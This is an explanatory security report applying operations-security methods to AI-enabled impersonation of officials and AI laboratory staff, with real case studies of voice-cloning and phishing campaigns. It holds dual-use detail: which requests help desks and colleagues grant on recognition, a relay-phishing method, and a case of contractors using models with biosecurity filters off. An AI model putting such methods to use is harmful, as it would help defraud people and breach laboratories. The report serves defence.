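# Public recordings and writings as raw material for AI impersonation of officials and AI laboratory staff

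## Operations security and AI impersonation

Operations security (OPSEC) is a five-step process for finding and controlling unclassified information that an adversary could piece together and use. The US military developed it during the Vietnam War, when the enemy seemed to know about air raids before the aircraft arrived. The information is often mundane, such as a maintenance schedule or a routine flight notice, but a patient observer can infer something important from it.

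Software can imitate a particular person's voice from a sample of their speech, and language models can imitate a person's writing style. Public officials leave hours of recorded speech, as do many researchers and executives at AI laboratories, the companies that build the most advanced AI models. An impersonator can use these recordings, along with some writings and a few personal details, to pose as a particular real person and get a recipient to grant a request. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) traces such activity back to 2023. The impostors had posed as White House and Cabinet-level officials and members of Congress, and their targets included the officials' relatives and acquaintances. At an AI laboratory, an impersonator would seek privileged access, meaning the ability to reach or change things most staff cannot,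 such as model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), production systems or other people's credentials.

### Purple Dragon

By the summer of 1966, the American bombing campaign in Vietnam was doing less damage than its planners expected. According to *PURPLE DRAGON* (1993), a declassified history from the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, the agency's analysts had found North Vietnamese stations broadcasting alerts ahead of B-52 strikes. Senior commanders thought it unlikely that the enemy could read the most secure American codes or had enough spies to learn of every mission. That left the possibility that US forces were giving the missions away themselves.

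The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officers of the US armed services, authorised a survey under the cover name Purple Dragon, and its teams began work in December 1966. With little guidance, they decided to "put ourselves in the position of the adversary" and follow each operation from its conception to its aftermath, giving small details as much attention as large ones. One likely giveaway for the B-52s was a public flight notice. International aviation rules required a flight plan whenever an aircraft passed from one air traffic control zone to another, and the receiving centre then broadcast a notice with the altitude, route and times. Neighbouring centres needed this information, but anyone else listening could also learn it.

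In December 1966, the two North Vietnamese stations the agency was following gave alerts on 34 percent of B-52 strikes, on average eight and a half hours ahead. In April 1967, after commanders had adopted the teams' recommendations, the stations gave alerts on 5 percent of strikes, on average less than thirty minutes ahead. This before-and-after count covers only two stations, and the enemy may have moved some alerts elsewhere, but the drop is large for four months.

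The method that helped the B-52s left a leak largely open in the fighter-bomber raids on North Vietnam. The teams considered changing the radio procedures for mid-air refuelling but dropped the idea. Enemy radar could already detect the approaching aircraft, so the change would have complicated refuelling without reducing the enemy's warning time much.

The Purple Dragon team also coined the name "operations security", according to *Origin of OPSEC*, a US Energy Department page. Before the war ended, the Joint Staff required US commands everywhere to run such programmes. The Reagan White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 298* later extended the five-step process to civilian agencies with national security work.

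### The five steps

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Operations Security* (2016), also known as Joint Publication 3-13.3, gives a full public account of the process. It has since been replaced. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart of March 2025, instead lists *Joint Operations Security*, which only holders of a military access card can open. The 2016 text is therefore still the one outsiders can study, and it rests on three definitions.

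Critical information means the specific facts about one's own intentions, capabilities and activities that an adversary needs to plan and act effectively. It may be classified or unclassified. An indicator is an observable action or open-source item that an adversary can interpret, alone or with others, to derive critical information. A vulnerability exists only when one's own actions supply indicators that the adversary can collect, interpret correctly and use in time. If any of these conditions is missing, there is no vulnerability, however much information is available.

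The process starts with a short list of critical information, because denying an adversary everything is seldom realistic. Next, in threat analysis, planners ask who the adversary is, what they want, how they collect information, and what they already know. That last question includes what it is too late to protect, which comes up immediately for an official whose speeches have been online for ten years. In the third step, vulnerability analysis, planners compare the indicators an activity gives off with the adversary's means of collecting them.

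Risk assessment, the fourth step, weighs the drawbacks of each countermeasure against the harm it would prevent. If a countermeasure would hurt the mission more than the adversary could, the Joint Chiefs of Staff call it inappropriate, and the commander has to approve the decision to go without it. For companies and private individuals, *Understanding OPSEC* (2023), a bulletin from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), reduces the step to multiplying threat, vulnerability and impact. The formula is crude, but it shows that a high-impact loss carries little risk if nobody can exploit the vulnerability.

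The last step is to apply the chosen countermeasures and check whether they work. They can backfire. For example, camouflaging a building for the first time suggests that something is about to happen there.

### What makes an indicator useful

The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe indicators by five characteristics: signature, associations, profiles, contrasts and exposure. Their best example is an observer at a fighter base spotting a distinctive piece of ground equipment known to be for servicing strategic bombers. They use it to explain associations and contrasts, but it also illustrates the other three.

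The equipment has a *signature*, a feature that makes it stand out. Signatures are strongest when unique and stable. This equipment goes with bombers, so an analyst needs few other observations to be sure of its significance. A person's signature might be an accent, a way of pausing, or the same two words at the end of every email. A colleague can recognize a caller within a second because such features are unique, and last year's recording still sounds like the person because the features are stable.

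*Associations* are the links between an indicator and other information. An analyst who sees equipment used for bombers concludes that bombers have arrived or soon will, and looks for further signs to confirm it. Organisational patterns also allow such inferences, so someone who has found an infantry battalion's headquarters and one of its companies can presume that the rest is nearby. The acknowledgements in a research paper, a photograph from a team dinner, or a job title that implies a boss and an assistant can similarly help a stranger work out who would be used to taking requests from whom.

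An activity's *profile* is the combination of all its signatures and associations. An aircraft deployment has a recognisable profile, made up of smaller ones for fuel, munitions, communications and so on. A person's profile includes working hours, travel, current projects, colleagues and turns of phrase, nearly all of which look trivial individually. The idea that harmless details can be revealing in combination is known in law as the mosaic theory, and *Information Environment* (2025), from the US Government Accountability Office, applies it to military personnel.

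A *contrast* is a departure from the usual profile. An observer who sees bombers at a fighter base, for example, would ask whether they have visited before, whether that was routine or during a crisis, and whether anything odd is happening at other bases. The Joint Chiefs of Staff rate contrasts as the most reliable means of detection, because an observer only has to notice a change, not understand it. For an individual, a contrast might be a post from an airport, an out-of-office reply or the announcement of a new job. Each marks a period in which an unfamiliar phone number or a hurried request would seem natural. Contrasts also help the defender, since a recipient who knows the real person may notice that a request does not fit. This becomes less likely as the impostor gathers more of the person's profile.

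*Exposure* covers when, for how long and how often the indicator is in view. An observer who glimpses equipment once may only wonder about it, but equipment that appears every week becomes part of the known pattern. The comparison with people starts to weaken here, because a ground crew can end the equipment's exposure by towing it into a hangar. A recorded talk stays in view long after the speaker finishes, and copies can survive after the original host deletes it.

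### From a fact to an ability

In the bomber example, the adversary learns something. Someone who collects an official's voice may learn nothing, since everyone who has met the official knows how they sound, but gains the means to impersonate them. Defenders therefore need to keep both facts and this ability from adversaries.

Military doctrine already covers impersonation to a small extent. Under vulnerability analysis, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ask whether the adversary could use the information "to conduct their own operation", and they list control of uniforms, passes and badges as one sign that a unit is practising OPSEC properly. A thief learns little from a stolen badge but can use it to get through a gate. A voice sample is more like the badge than like the flight notice, which is useful for what it reveals. But a security office can cancel a badge and print another, and it can't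 do that with a voice.

Much of classical OPSEC consists of keeping things quiet until they no longer matter. A notice about Tuesday's flight, for example, is worthless to the enemy on Wednesday. But a reference recording, the sample of real speech used to make a voice clone, stays useful for as long as the speaker sounds roughly the same, and an impostor can use it for any number of requests.

The largest change is that an impostor gains nothing unless a recipient, either a person or an automated system, grants the request. North Vietnamese gunners could act on a warning without persuading anyone. The recipient's decision gives the defender a second place to intervene.

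Ordinary facts still matter. A cloned voice makes the caller sound like the right person, and the facts make the request sound like something that person would ask for. US officials worry that adversaries will assemble "targeting packages" on government employees to make phishing emails and other scams more effective, according to Federal News Network's *Agencies are on the hook to increase ‘operations security’ training, education*. The impostors in the FBI warning of December 2025 also chatted with their targets about current events.

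### Account takeover and public fakes

In an account takeover, the attacker controls the victim's real account. The messages come from the right address and the attacker can read old conversations, so taking down the victim's public recordings would do almost nothing to help. The remedy is stronger login protection. An impostor who writes from a new account, as one did in 2025 under the name of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio, has neither advantage and must rely on resembling the victim and seeming plausible.

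Impersonation and account takeover often occur in sequence. In a May 2025 notice, the FBI (2025) described senders who posed as senior officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages to build rapport with recipients before getting into their personal accounts. An intruder can then use such an account to approach its owner's contacts. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had warned of this danger in 2016, when they said that attackers hijack social media accounts to attack other users.

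Fakes aimed at the general public pose a different problem. A forged video of a minister may mislead a million viewers, none of whom has a decision to make. Mass fraud is similar. The FBI has described criminals who posed as its own complaints staff, and used AI-generated videos as promotional material, to cheat victims of earlier scams. These victims can lose their own money, but they cannot give the criminals access to anyone else's systems.

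FEDagent's *Cyber Scams Impersonating U.S. Officials Nearly Double in 2025* (2026) gives the FBI's complaint counts for government impersonation as 14,200 in 2023, 17,300 in 2024 and 32,500 in 2025, with losses of roughly $800 million in 2025. The category includes callers who merely claim to be from some agency, many of them in overseas call centres. The counts show that this kind of fraud is growing fast, but they don't measure how often someone imitated a named official to a recipient who controlled something sensitive.

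### Identification, authentication and authorisation

Suppose someone calls the help desk at an AI laboratory, gives the name of a senior engineer and asks for a password reset. The name and the number on the screen are *identification*, a claim about who is calling. *Authentication* is the test of that claim, and here the help-desk worker's only test is recognising the engineer's voice. *Authorisation* determines whether the real engineer would be allowed a reset over the phone.

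A familiar voice on the telephone has long served to both identify and authenticate a caller, which was reasonable while only a rare mimic could fake it. Now that voices can be cloned, a voice still indicates whom a caller claims to be, but it is no longer evidence that the claim is true. Authorisation is a separate safeguard, and it tends to be weak in workplaces that run on deference. An impostor who passes as the director can get anything from staff who will do whatever the director asks, but passing as the director is not enough to obtain model weights if no single person may release them.

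One kind of defence is an *exposure audit*, a systematic review of a person's traces (any publicly obtainable recording, text or fact about them) to decide which to remove, restrict or accept. The other is *authentication redesign*, which changes what counts as proof of identity so that seeming to be the right person is no longer enough. It might require an out-of-band check, in which the recipient confirms the request through a second channel that the requester did not choose. Two-person approval, which requires two authorised people to each approve an action before it goes ahead, is strictly a rule about authorisation, but in practice it belongs with authentication redesign.

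Under the OPSEC definition of a vulnerability, an audit is meant to stop the adversary from collecting material, and redesign is meant to stop them from acting on it. Neither does much to stop them from interpreting it, the step that AI has made easier; GAO auditors note that AI speeds up the combining of data about individuals. The two measures also burden different people. An audit requires officials to say less in public, or in fewer places, which they often cannot do. Redesign requires every recipient to accept some delay, including on the many days when the caller is genuine. The Joint Chiefs of Staff prefer the countermeasure that gives the most protection with the least damage to the work itself. For recordings already in public archives, an audit may be in much the same position as the Purple Dragon teams were with enemy radar.

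## Listing the people and the requests to protect

The first step of the OPSEC process produces a short list of critical information. The Joint Chiefs of Staff draw it up from the questions an adversary is likely to ask about an operation, such as which forces are available or when they will move. Someone planning an impersonation wants to know who would do something useful for the person being imitated without checking who was really asking. A list based on that question consists of requests, each with a person worth imitating and a recipient who could grant it.

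### Requests granted on recognition

A recipient grants a request on recognition when a voice, a name on a screen, a writing style or a few familiar details are enough to persuade them. Seven kinds of request are worth reviewing in almost any organisation: resetting a password or other credential, adding a new device to an account, inviting someone to a group chat, sending a document, making a payment, introducing one contact to another, and approving a code change or a release.

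Payments and documents benefit an impostor immediately, while the other requests mostly help with further deception. A password reset gives the impostor access to everything the account can reach, and a place in a group chat makes a stranger look like someone the other members already trust. Introductions are easy to overlook because they disclose nothing confidential. But an ambassador who introduces "the minister" to the head of a bank has vouched for the impostor, and the head of the bank is unlikely to check the impostor's identity.

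Many security offices already keep an inventory of secrets, but it is a poor starting point because it leaves out much of what an impostor would ask for. An impostor might ask for a new phone to be added to an account, or for a friendly introduction. Neither is a secret, but both can lead to secrets. The inventory also includes a lot that nobody would hand over because of a phone call, since the procedure for releasing it is the same whoever asks.

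The people who receive requests know which ones are granted because the requester is recognised. Written policy is a poor guide, because it may require a ticket and a return call while the person on the night shift skips both for a voice they know. It is more useful to ask a finance officer or a help-desk worker what they did the last time the person who might be impersonated wanted something in a hurry. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want every staff section to help identify critical information, since each handles different material, and note that people outside the organisation may hold some of it too. For impersonation, the people to consult include the travel office, the outside IT contractor and the relative who answers the home phone.

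### A worked example

The entries below are invented, as are the three people they cover: an energy minister, the aide who runs her office, and an infrastructure engineer at an AI laboratory who maintains the computers that train and run the models.

| Person imitated | Request | Recipient | Channel | Proof now accepted | Can the harm be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | Join a private group chat | A foreign minister | Messaging app | Name, photograph and style of writing | No. Members can remove the account but it has already read the messages |
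| Minister | Introduction to the head of a bank | An ambassador | Voice message | Voice | Partly, if the ambassador hears of it in time to warn the bank |
| Aide | Send tomorrow's briefing note | A policy official | Phone, then personal email | Knowing that the meeting is tomorrow | No |
| Aide | Pay a hotel deposit to a new account | Finance office | Email | Name and details of the trip | Sometimes, if the bank acts quickly |
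| Aide | Add a new phone to the minister's account | The department's help desk | Phone | Staff number and a confident manner | Partly. The help desk can cut off the phone but cannot recall what it downloaded |
| Engineer | Reset a password and replace a lost security key | The laboratory's help desk | Phone | Employee number and manager's name | Partly, depending on how soon someone notices |
| Engineer | Approve an urgent change to access rules | A teammate | Voice call | Voice and knowledge of the project | Partly. The teammate can reverse the change but not what happened meanwhile |
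| Engineer | Give a new account access to an unreleased model | A colleague who manages access | Work chat | Name and familiar tone | Partly. The colleague can close the account but its user keeps the answers |

The three people in the table account for eight recipients, few of whom would think of themselves as guarding anything. An outsider could imitate or find out everything in the proof column. Even a staff number, which feels like a secret, tends to appear on badges, forms and payslips.

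The last column helps decide which rows to deal with first. The payment would probably cause the most alarm, but the size of the loss is known and the money can sometimes be recovered. Sending the briefing note loses no money, but the disclosure can't be undone once a stranger has read it. Resets and new devices fall in between, and their harm depends mostly on how long the impostor goes unnoticed.

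A 2026 incident at Anthropic, the AI laboratory that makes the Claude models, shows how long improper access can go unnoticed, though it involved a technical flaw and not impersonation. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms had obtained a key that let them use the company's models outside their assigned work. The route had been open for several weeks when an outside tip alerted Anthropic, which then contained the problem within 90 minutes. An impostor's new account could also go unnoticed, since it would look like any other account a colleague had approved.

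### Authority and access

People well outside the minister's department would act on her word. Many of them have never spoken to her, so they can only compare a caller's voice with the one they have heard on the news, and a voice clone of her would be made from such broadcasts. She has little technical access, though. She couldn't reset a colleague's password and may not know which system holds the department's files.

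The engineer has perhaps given one conference talk, and no ambassador would act on his word. Inside the laboratory, though, he can restart servers, change settings and ask a colleague to review a change, even at midnight, without anyone finding it odd. His teammates talk to him every day and might notice an unfamiliar turn of phrase, but the help-desk worker may never have heard him speak. That worker would accept any plausible voice that came with the right details, so the scarcity of recordings of the engineer does not protect him there.

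Whether a person belongs on the list depends on what other people would do at their request. The amount of public material about them is a poor guide to this, though it affects how an impostor would imitate them and which defences would help.

Everyone on the list can also receive an impersonator's request. The aide acts on the minister's messages all day, and the engineer might well act on a call from someone who sounded like the laboratory's chief executive. A laboratory's impersonators can also target outsiders, and one real campaign involved impersonating an Anthropic employee. Each name is therefore worth trying in both columns.

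### Assistants and help desks

Assistants speak for someone else as part of their job. When a minister's aide writes that the minister would like the briefing note tonight, a policy official responds to the minister's authority without hearing her voice. An impostor can use that authority by imitating the aide, whom the official may know only by name and email sign-off. This could be easier than imitating the minister, and a request for a document would seem more natural coming from the aide. The aide also sees the minister's diary and has the private numbers of people who take her calls, and someone posing as the minister might trick the aide into sharing both.

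Help-desk staff spend much of their day helping people who have lost their usual proof of identity. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, examined how attackers might steal the weights of advanced AI models, drawing on interviews with 32 experts, including senior security staff from companies that build such models. The weak points it described included alternative ways into a system, such as the procedure for someone who has forgotten a password or lost a security key. Organisations often neglect these procedures while strengthening the main login. A security key is a small device that resists the fake login pages used to steal passwords, but an account that uses one is no more secure than the procedure for replacing it.

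RAND was especially worried about "break glass" access, which lets certain people bypass the normal controls in an emergency or for administrative or legal reasons. These people may work in the legal department or on the teams that keep software running, and some can reach every relevant encryption key. RAND observed that some of these departments know little about technology and are more vulnerable to attack. A lawyer with such access would appear on few lists of important AI staff, but could do more damage by granting a fraudulent request than a famous researcher could.

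### What AI laboratory staff can reach

Laboratories guard their model weights more closely than any other asset. The weights hold the results of training, so a thief avoids the expense of producing them. RAND cited estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and under half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) with it. A thief can also run a stolen copy without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

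How many people should be able to reach the weights? RAND set out five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker. At the second, everyone on the relevant development team may have access. The third, which is meant to withstand criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees, has much tighter limits:

| Kind of access to the weights | Most people allowed |
|---|---|
| Running one's own code on them, with a cap on how much data comes out | 100 |
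| Working with them directly on an isolated network | 50 |
| Making copies | 20 |

That makes between 100 and 170 people, depending on how far the groups overlap. These are suggested ceilings, not a count of any laboratory's staff. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND thought better software for handling weights would ease the conflict, because people could then do their work without being able to copy the weights.

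RAND suggested a monthly limit on how much data each researcher can take out. If the limit were one gigabyte, copying a one-terabyte model through a single account would take more than 80 years. RAND advised planners to assume that a thief might need only a tenth of the data or less, but even a tenth would take more than eight years. An impostor who took over one researcher's account would get very little of the weights. They would gain more by getting permission to copy the whole file or getting someone to change the code that enforces the limit. RAND recommended that several people approve either request, and that a senior executive, such as the head of information security, be among those approving copies. These approvers belong on the list, even if they never touch the weights.

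Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes similar controls, including limits on outgoing data, stricter procedures for changing systems, control over what software runs on staff computers, and a form of two-person approval in which two parties must authorise sensitive access. Anthropic reported more than 100 controls in total, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

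Know-how is harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND successor to the 2024 report, covers the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. This knowledge is in code, documents and chat messages, and in the heads of researchers, executives and many other staff. Some of the most valuable ideas take only a few sentences to explain, and experts at the RAND team's workshop said that one could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

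An impostor might get an idea of this kind from a colleague's answer to a friendly technical question, without needing anyone's password, so "explain how this works" is worth listing beside the request for a document. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that stolen weights can be used immediately, whereas a stolen technique can improve every model the thief goes on to train. The technique is worth much less to a thief without the computing power and engineers to apply it, though such a thief could sell it to someone who has them.

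Laboratories also hold security findings that they have chosen not to publish. In December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The two companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. By the first half of 2027, they intend to move their own systems to newer standards, which the weaknesses do not affect.

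Findings like these combine the worst features of the other assets, because the essential idea may be short enough to pass on in a conversation and nobody can take it back afterwards. The danger shrinks as the rest of the world changes its cryptography, so the people who know the details might need their own rows for only a few years. The officials whom the companies have briefed should have rows too, since an impostor could pose as a government contact asking a researcher for clarification, or as a researcher asking an official.

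### Unreleased models

An impostor could take away weights, techniques or findings, but just being able to use an unreleased model can also be valuable. Requests for that access are far more ordinary, because staff need accounts to test new models and colleagues set them up all the time.

Until recently there was less reason to impersonate lab staff to get access to a model, because anyone who wanted one close to the best could usually pay for it. That is changing, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. The sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than anything they have released, and that many employees no longer believe the strongest can be safely released. Staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models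 for internal use only.

These sources are anonymous, and people alarmed about a technology are more likely to talk to reporters about it. But public evidence points the same way. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in an August risk report that it had a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. An unreleased Claude model also helped produce the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. The cryptographic weaknesses were found during tests of unreleased models.

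If the strongest models stay inside the laboratories, outsiders cannot buy access, and the people who can grant it become more attractive to imitate or deceive. An internal model may also have fewer restrictions than a public one. For about two weeks, the contractors in the 2026 incident had access to Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological information. They did not take model weights or gain access to customer data. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have tightened security around their most capable models and are adding safeguards to stop both internal and commercial models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. Such safeguards would limit what an impostor could do with an account, but they would not stop a deceived employee from opening one for the impostor.

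The incident also shows that a list of employees is too narrow. The contractors worked for other companies, and the key they obtained gave them access to models they had no reason to use. Anyone who can issue, extend or restore access to an unreleased model, or loosen its restrictions, should have a row, regardless of employer. Anthropic's 2025 account describes a process for exempting vetted outside users from some of its filters when their legitimate work requires it. Whoever approves those exemptions is a recipient, and an impostor might want to pose as one of the vetted users.

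### Lists that are too short or too long

If the list in the invented example had been drawn up by rank, it would have included only the minister. Six of the eight rows would be missing, including every route into the laboratory. Senior people do need protection, because so many others act on their word. But a laboratory's chief executive doesn't need to handle model weights daily, and might not have access to them if the laboratory kept to RAND's limits. Even at its highest security level, where RAND described personal protection against the most capable states, it included the individuals who handle sensitive material alongside executives.

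The opposite mistake is to list everyone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues lend this approach some support, since valuable know-how is spread widely among staff. But a laboratory with 2,000 employees and seven kinds of request would have 14,000 rows, and nobody would keep them up to date or find the dangerous ones. Recipients would also face the same extra check for a lunch booking as for a change to access rules, and would soon learn to approve both without checking. OPSEC planners keep their list of critical information short for much the same reason.

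Most of the 14,000 rows repeat the same few requests. For example, any employee who loses a security key calls the same help desk, where the worker asks every caller the same questions. One row, with "any employee" in the first column, covers them all, and fixing that procedure protects all 2,000 people without a separate review of each. Individual rows can then go to people for whom a granted request would do unusual or lasting harm, such as those who can approve a copy of the weights, those who know a withheld finding, and those who hold "break glass" access.

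A laboratory can also shorten the list by changing who has access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing knowledge into compartments so that fewer people hold a complete picture, and under RAND's third level, permissions lapse unless someone renews them. Both measures make work less convenient and collaboration harder. But when an engineer gives up access he no longer uses, the laboratory has one fewer person to protect from imitation, however many recordings of him exist.

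The finished list would save an impostor a lot of work, so only a few people should have all of it. The help desk, for example, needs only the rows for requests it receives. The list also goes out of date whenever someone on it changes jobs. If the aide leaves the minister's office, the finance officer may keep accepting requests in her name until someone tells him she has left.

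## Studying how real impersonations were carried out

Once an organisation has listed the requests worth protecting, the second OPSEC step is threat analysis, which means working out who might make those requests fraudulently. Past impersonations help answer each of its questions, from who the adversary is to what they already know. An impostor also has to persuade a recipient, so it helps to record the channel, the request, the result and what stopped any failed attempt.

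Investigators seldom learn which recordings or web pages an impostor studied, so the traces described below are mostly inferred from what recipients heard or read.

### Texts and calls in officials' names

The FBI described the widest campaign in two notices in 2025. In May it dated the start of the activity to April 2025. In December it traced the activity back to 2023 and listed what the impostors did after making contact. Most began with a text message about a subject the recipient knew well, and almost immediately asked to move to an encrypted app such as Signal or WhatsApp. There they might ask about trade negotiations, offer a meeting with the president, or tell the recipient that a company was considering them for its board. Some then asked for a copy of a passport, a transfer to a foreign bank, or an introduction to someone the recipient knew.

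Impostors also asked for authentication codes. According to the FBI, a recipient who shares the code may let the impostor sync a device with the recipient's contact list. The impostor then has the private numbers of people who are used to hearing from the recipient, and can contact them next.

Stolen contacts apparently helped someone impersonate Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that senators, governors and business executives had received texts and calls from someone claiming to be her, and that some of them had heard a voice like hers. Wiles told associates that someone had hacked the contacts on her personal phone. One request was for a list of people the president might pardon. Some recipients grew suspicious when the caller asked questions that Wiles would have known the answers to or, in one instance, asked for a cash transfer.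 Wiles is known for keeping a fairly low public profile, but that did not protect her.

In June 2025 someone opened a Signal account with a display name that looked like a State Department email address for Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State. According to a department cable, the impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. The impostor left voicemails for at least two of them and invited another by text to talk on Signal. The department believed the impostor had used AI to imitate Rubio's voice and writing style, and wanted information or access to accounts. Officials told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated.

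None of the five worked for the State Department, so its security rules did not apply to them. According to the cable, the campaign posed no direct cyber threat to the department, but information the department had shared with these people could leak if the impostor got into their accounts.

### Calls that cost money

In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected fraud, but stopped doubting after joining a video call in which the chief financial officer and several colleagues seemed to be present. The fraudsters received HK$200 million, about $25 million, in 15 transfers to five bank accounts. The employee learned the truth only after contacting head office. Hong Kong police said that everyone else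 on the call was fake, and that the fraudsters had made the fakes from publicly available footage.

The faces and voices on the call persuaded the Arup employee after a name and a cover story had not been enough. The colleagues on the call probably helped as much as the chief financial officer. They seemed to be independent witnesses, but the fraudsters controlled all of them.

About a year later, Italian business leaders took calls from people who claimed to work for Guido Crosetto, the defence minister, and then from a voice like Crosetto's. The voice asked for about a million euros to free Italian journalists held in the Middle East and promised that the Bank of Italy would repay the money. Iran had released a detained Italian journalist, Cecilia Sala, a month earlier, so the story was easy to believe. The targets included the fashion designer Giorgio Armani and Massimo Moratti, a former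 owner of the football club Inter Milan, who sent nearly a million euros. Crosetto made the fraud public after hearing from a businessman the callers had approached, and police traced the money to a Dutch account and froze it.

The two frauds used different technology but similar pretexts, a secret acquisition and a secret ransom, which both gave the recipient a respectable reason not to ask anyone else about the request. The Italian callers also posed first as the minister's staff, much as a real minister's office would call, so the recipient had already accepted the call as official by the time the impostor posing as the minister came on the line.

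### Emails in a congressman's name

In July 2025, several organisations with an interest in US–China trade received emails that appeared to come from John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The emails asked for comments on draft sanctions legislation, and the attachment carried malware. SecureWorld's *China-Linked APT41 Targets U.S. Trade Policy Stakeholders in Cyber Espionage* (2025) gives the committee's list of targets, which included law firms, think tanks, business groups, public agencies and at least one foreign government. The emails coincided with trade talks in Sweden that ended in an extension of the tariff truce.

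SecurityWeek reported that the group responsible, known as APT41 or TA415, is a Chengdu-based private contractor to the Chinese government. MITRE ATT&CK's *Social Engineering*, part of a public catalogue of hacking methods, records that the group had previously posed as an employee of a video game developer. In the same summer as the Moolenaar emails, it also posed as the US-China Business Council, according to The Hacker News (2025).

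The Moolenaar emails could be written without a recording of him or a study of his prose. Committee chairs routinely ask interested parties about bills, and his name, his committee's business and the dates of the trade talks were all public information that he could hardly have withheld. The committee found out about the emails because puzzled recipients started calling its staff. It is not publicly known whether any of the targets' computers were infected.

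### TA419 and the AI policy experts

The case closest to an AI laboratory's own concerns involves a group that the email security company Proofpoint calls TA419. Mascellino (2026) notes in *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* that Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), published around the start of October, was the first public report on the group. By then TA419 had been trying for about a year and a half to steal passwords from people at think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan.

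In February 2026 the group wrote to an AI policy analyst at an American think tank, posing as a senior Anthropic employee. The subject line was "Request for Feedback on Military Integration of Claude", according to Markovic's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026). The US military's use of Claude was highly controversial at the time, so the analyst could reasonably have expected Anthropic to want outside opinions on it.

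From 8 July the group impersonated Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House's science and technology office, and later Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist and foreign policy expert. Some emails invited the recipient to join a nonexistent "AI Policy Advisory Committee". Others asked for contributions to a report on AI export controls and supply chains for the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations.

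Otto (2026), in *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation*, described the group's two-stage method. The group first sent an email that contained no link and did not ask for anything sensitive, so a filter that looks for dangerous links would have found nothing to block. Anyone who replied received a link, supposedly to more information, that opened an imitation of the sign-in page for OneDrive, Microsoft's file-storage service. The page relayed to Microsoft whatever the victim typed, so the password and one-time code would work as usual and the group would capture the signed-in session.

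The link arrived after the recipient had chosen to answer the sender, which made them easier to deceive. People tend to examine a stranger's first message and relax afterwards, and a first message that asks for an opinion gives them little to examine.

TA419 probably needed very little public material for this. Parker's former title and field are part of the public record, and AI policy experts publish their work and contact details so that people will consult them. A former official is also convenient to imitate because recipients have no current government address to compare the email with, and because people who leave government often start new projects and invite others to join. Preventing these emails through an exposure audit would have required hiding the fact that Parker had worked at the White House.

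Alex Engler, who also used to work at the White House and now runs a University of Pennsylvania centre on media, technology and democracy, received one of the emails in Parker's name. He thought it "felt slightly, nebulously off" and asked others in the field, who helped him see that the sender was an impostor, according to a Reuters story that AsiaOne ran as *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026). This was an informal out-of-band check, because the sender had not chosen the people Engler asked. He could make it because he belonged to a small field. A newcomer might have had nobody to ask, and would have been more flattered by the invitation.

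The group targeted fewer than ten people at a handful of organisations. Proofpoint told Reuters that this suggested "an intelligence interest in US policymaking rather than technology theft alone". The company named no victims and, as Otto noted, did not say whether the group had got into any accounts. It based its attribution on the group's malware, internet infrastructure and choice of targets. It called the group China-aligned but did not link it directly to the Chinese government, which has long denied carrying out such operations.

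The Anthropic email was aimed at an outside analyst, not at Anthropic. The group relied on the employee's standing with the analyst, and neither the company's systems nor the employee's access to them played any part. A laboratory's own security staff would not see an email like this, because the impostor sends it to someone else's inbox. They may hear about it months later or not at all.

Proofpoint advised people whom the group might target to treat unexpected approaches about their subject as possible pretexts and to verify them through another medium. It advised organisations to adopt passkeys, sign-in credentials that work only with the genuine website. A passkey would not have worked on the false OneDrive page, even if the recipient had believed the emails.

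### Invented identities

Some attacks reported alongside these cases did not impersonate a real person. In May 2024, a Chinese-speaking group sent phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or installing malware) to fewer than ten people connected to one leading American AI organisation. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) reports that the emails came from a free email account, had an AI theme and carried malware. That October, OpenAI disclosed that hackers posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help had emailed its employees, and that its defences had kept the emails out of company inboxes.

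Anyone can send an email claiming to be a customer with a problem, and the recipient can't look the customer up. An exposure audit of senior researchers would not have affected such emails, except perhaps by hiding whom to target. The emails belong in the threat analysis because they show a group choosing a few named people at an AI company and sending them the kind of request that technical staff get every day.

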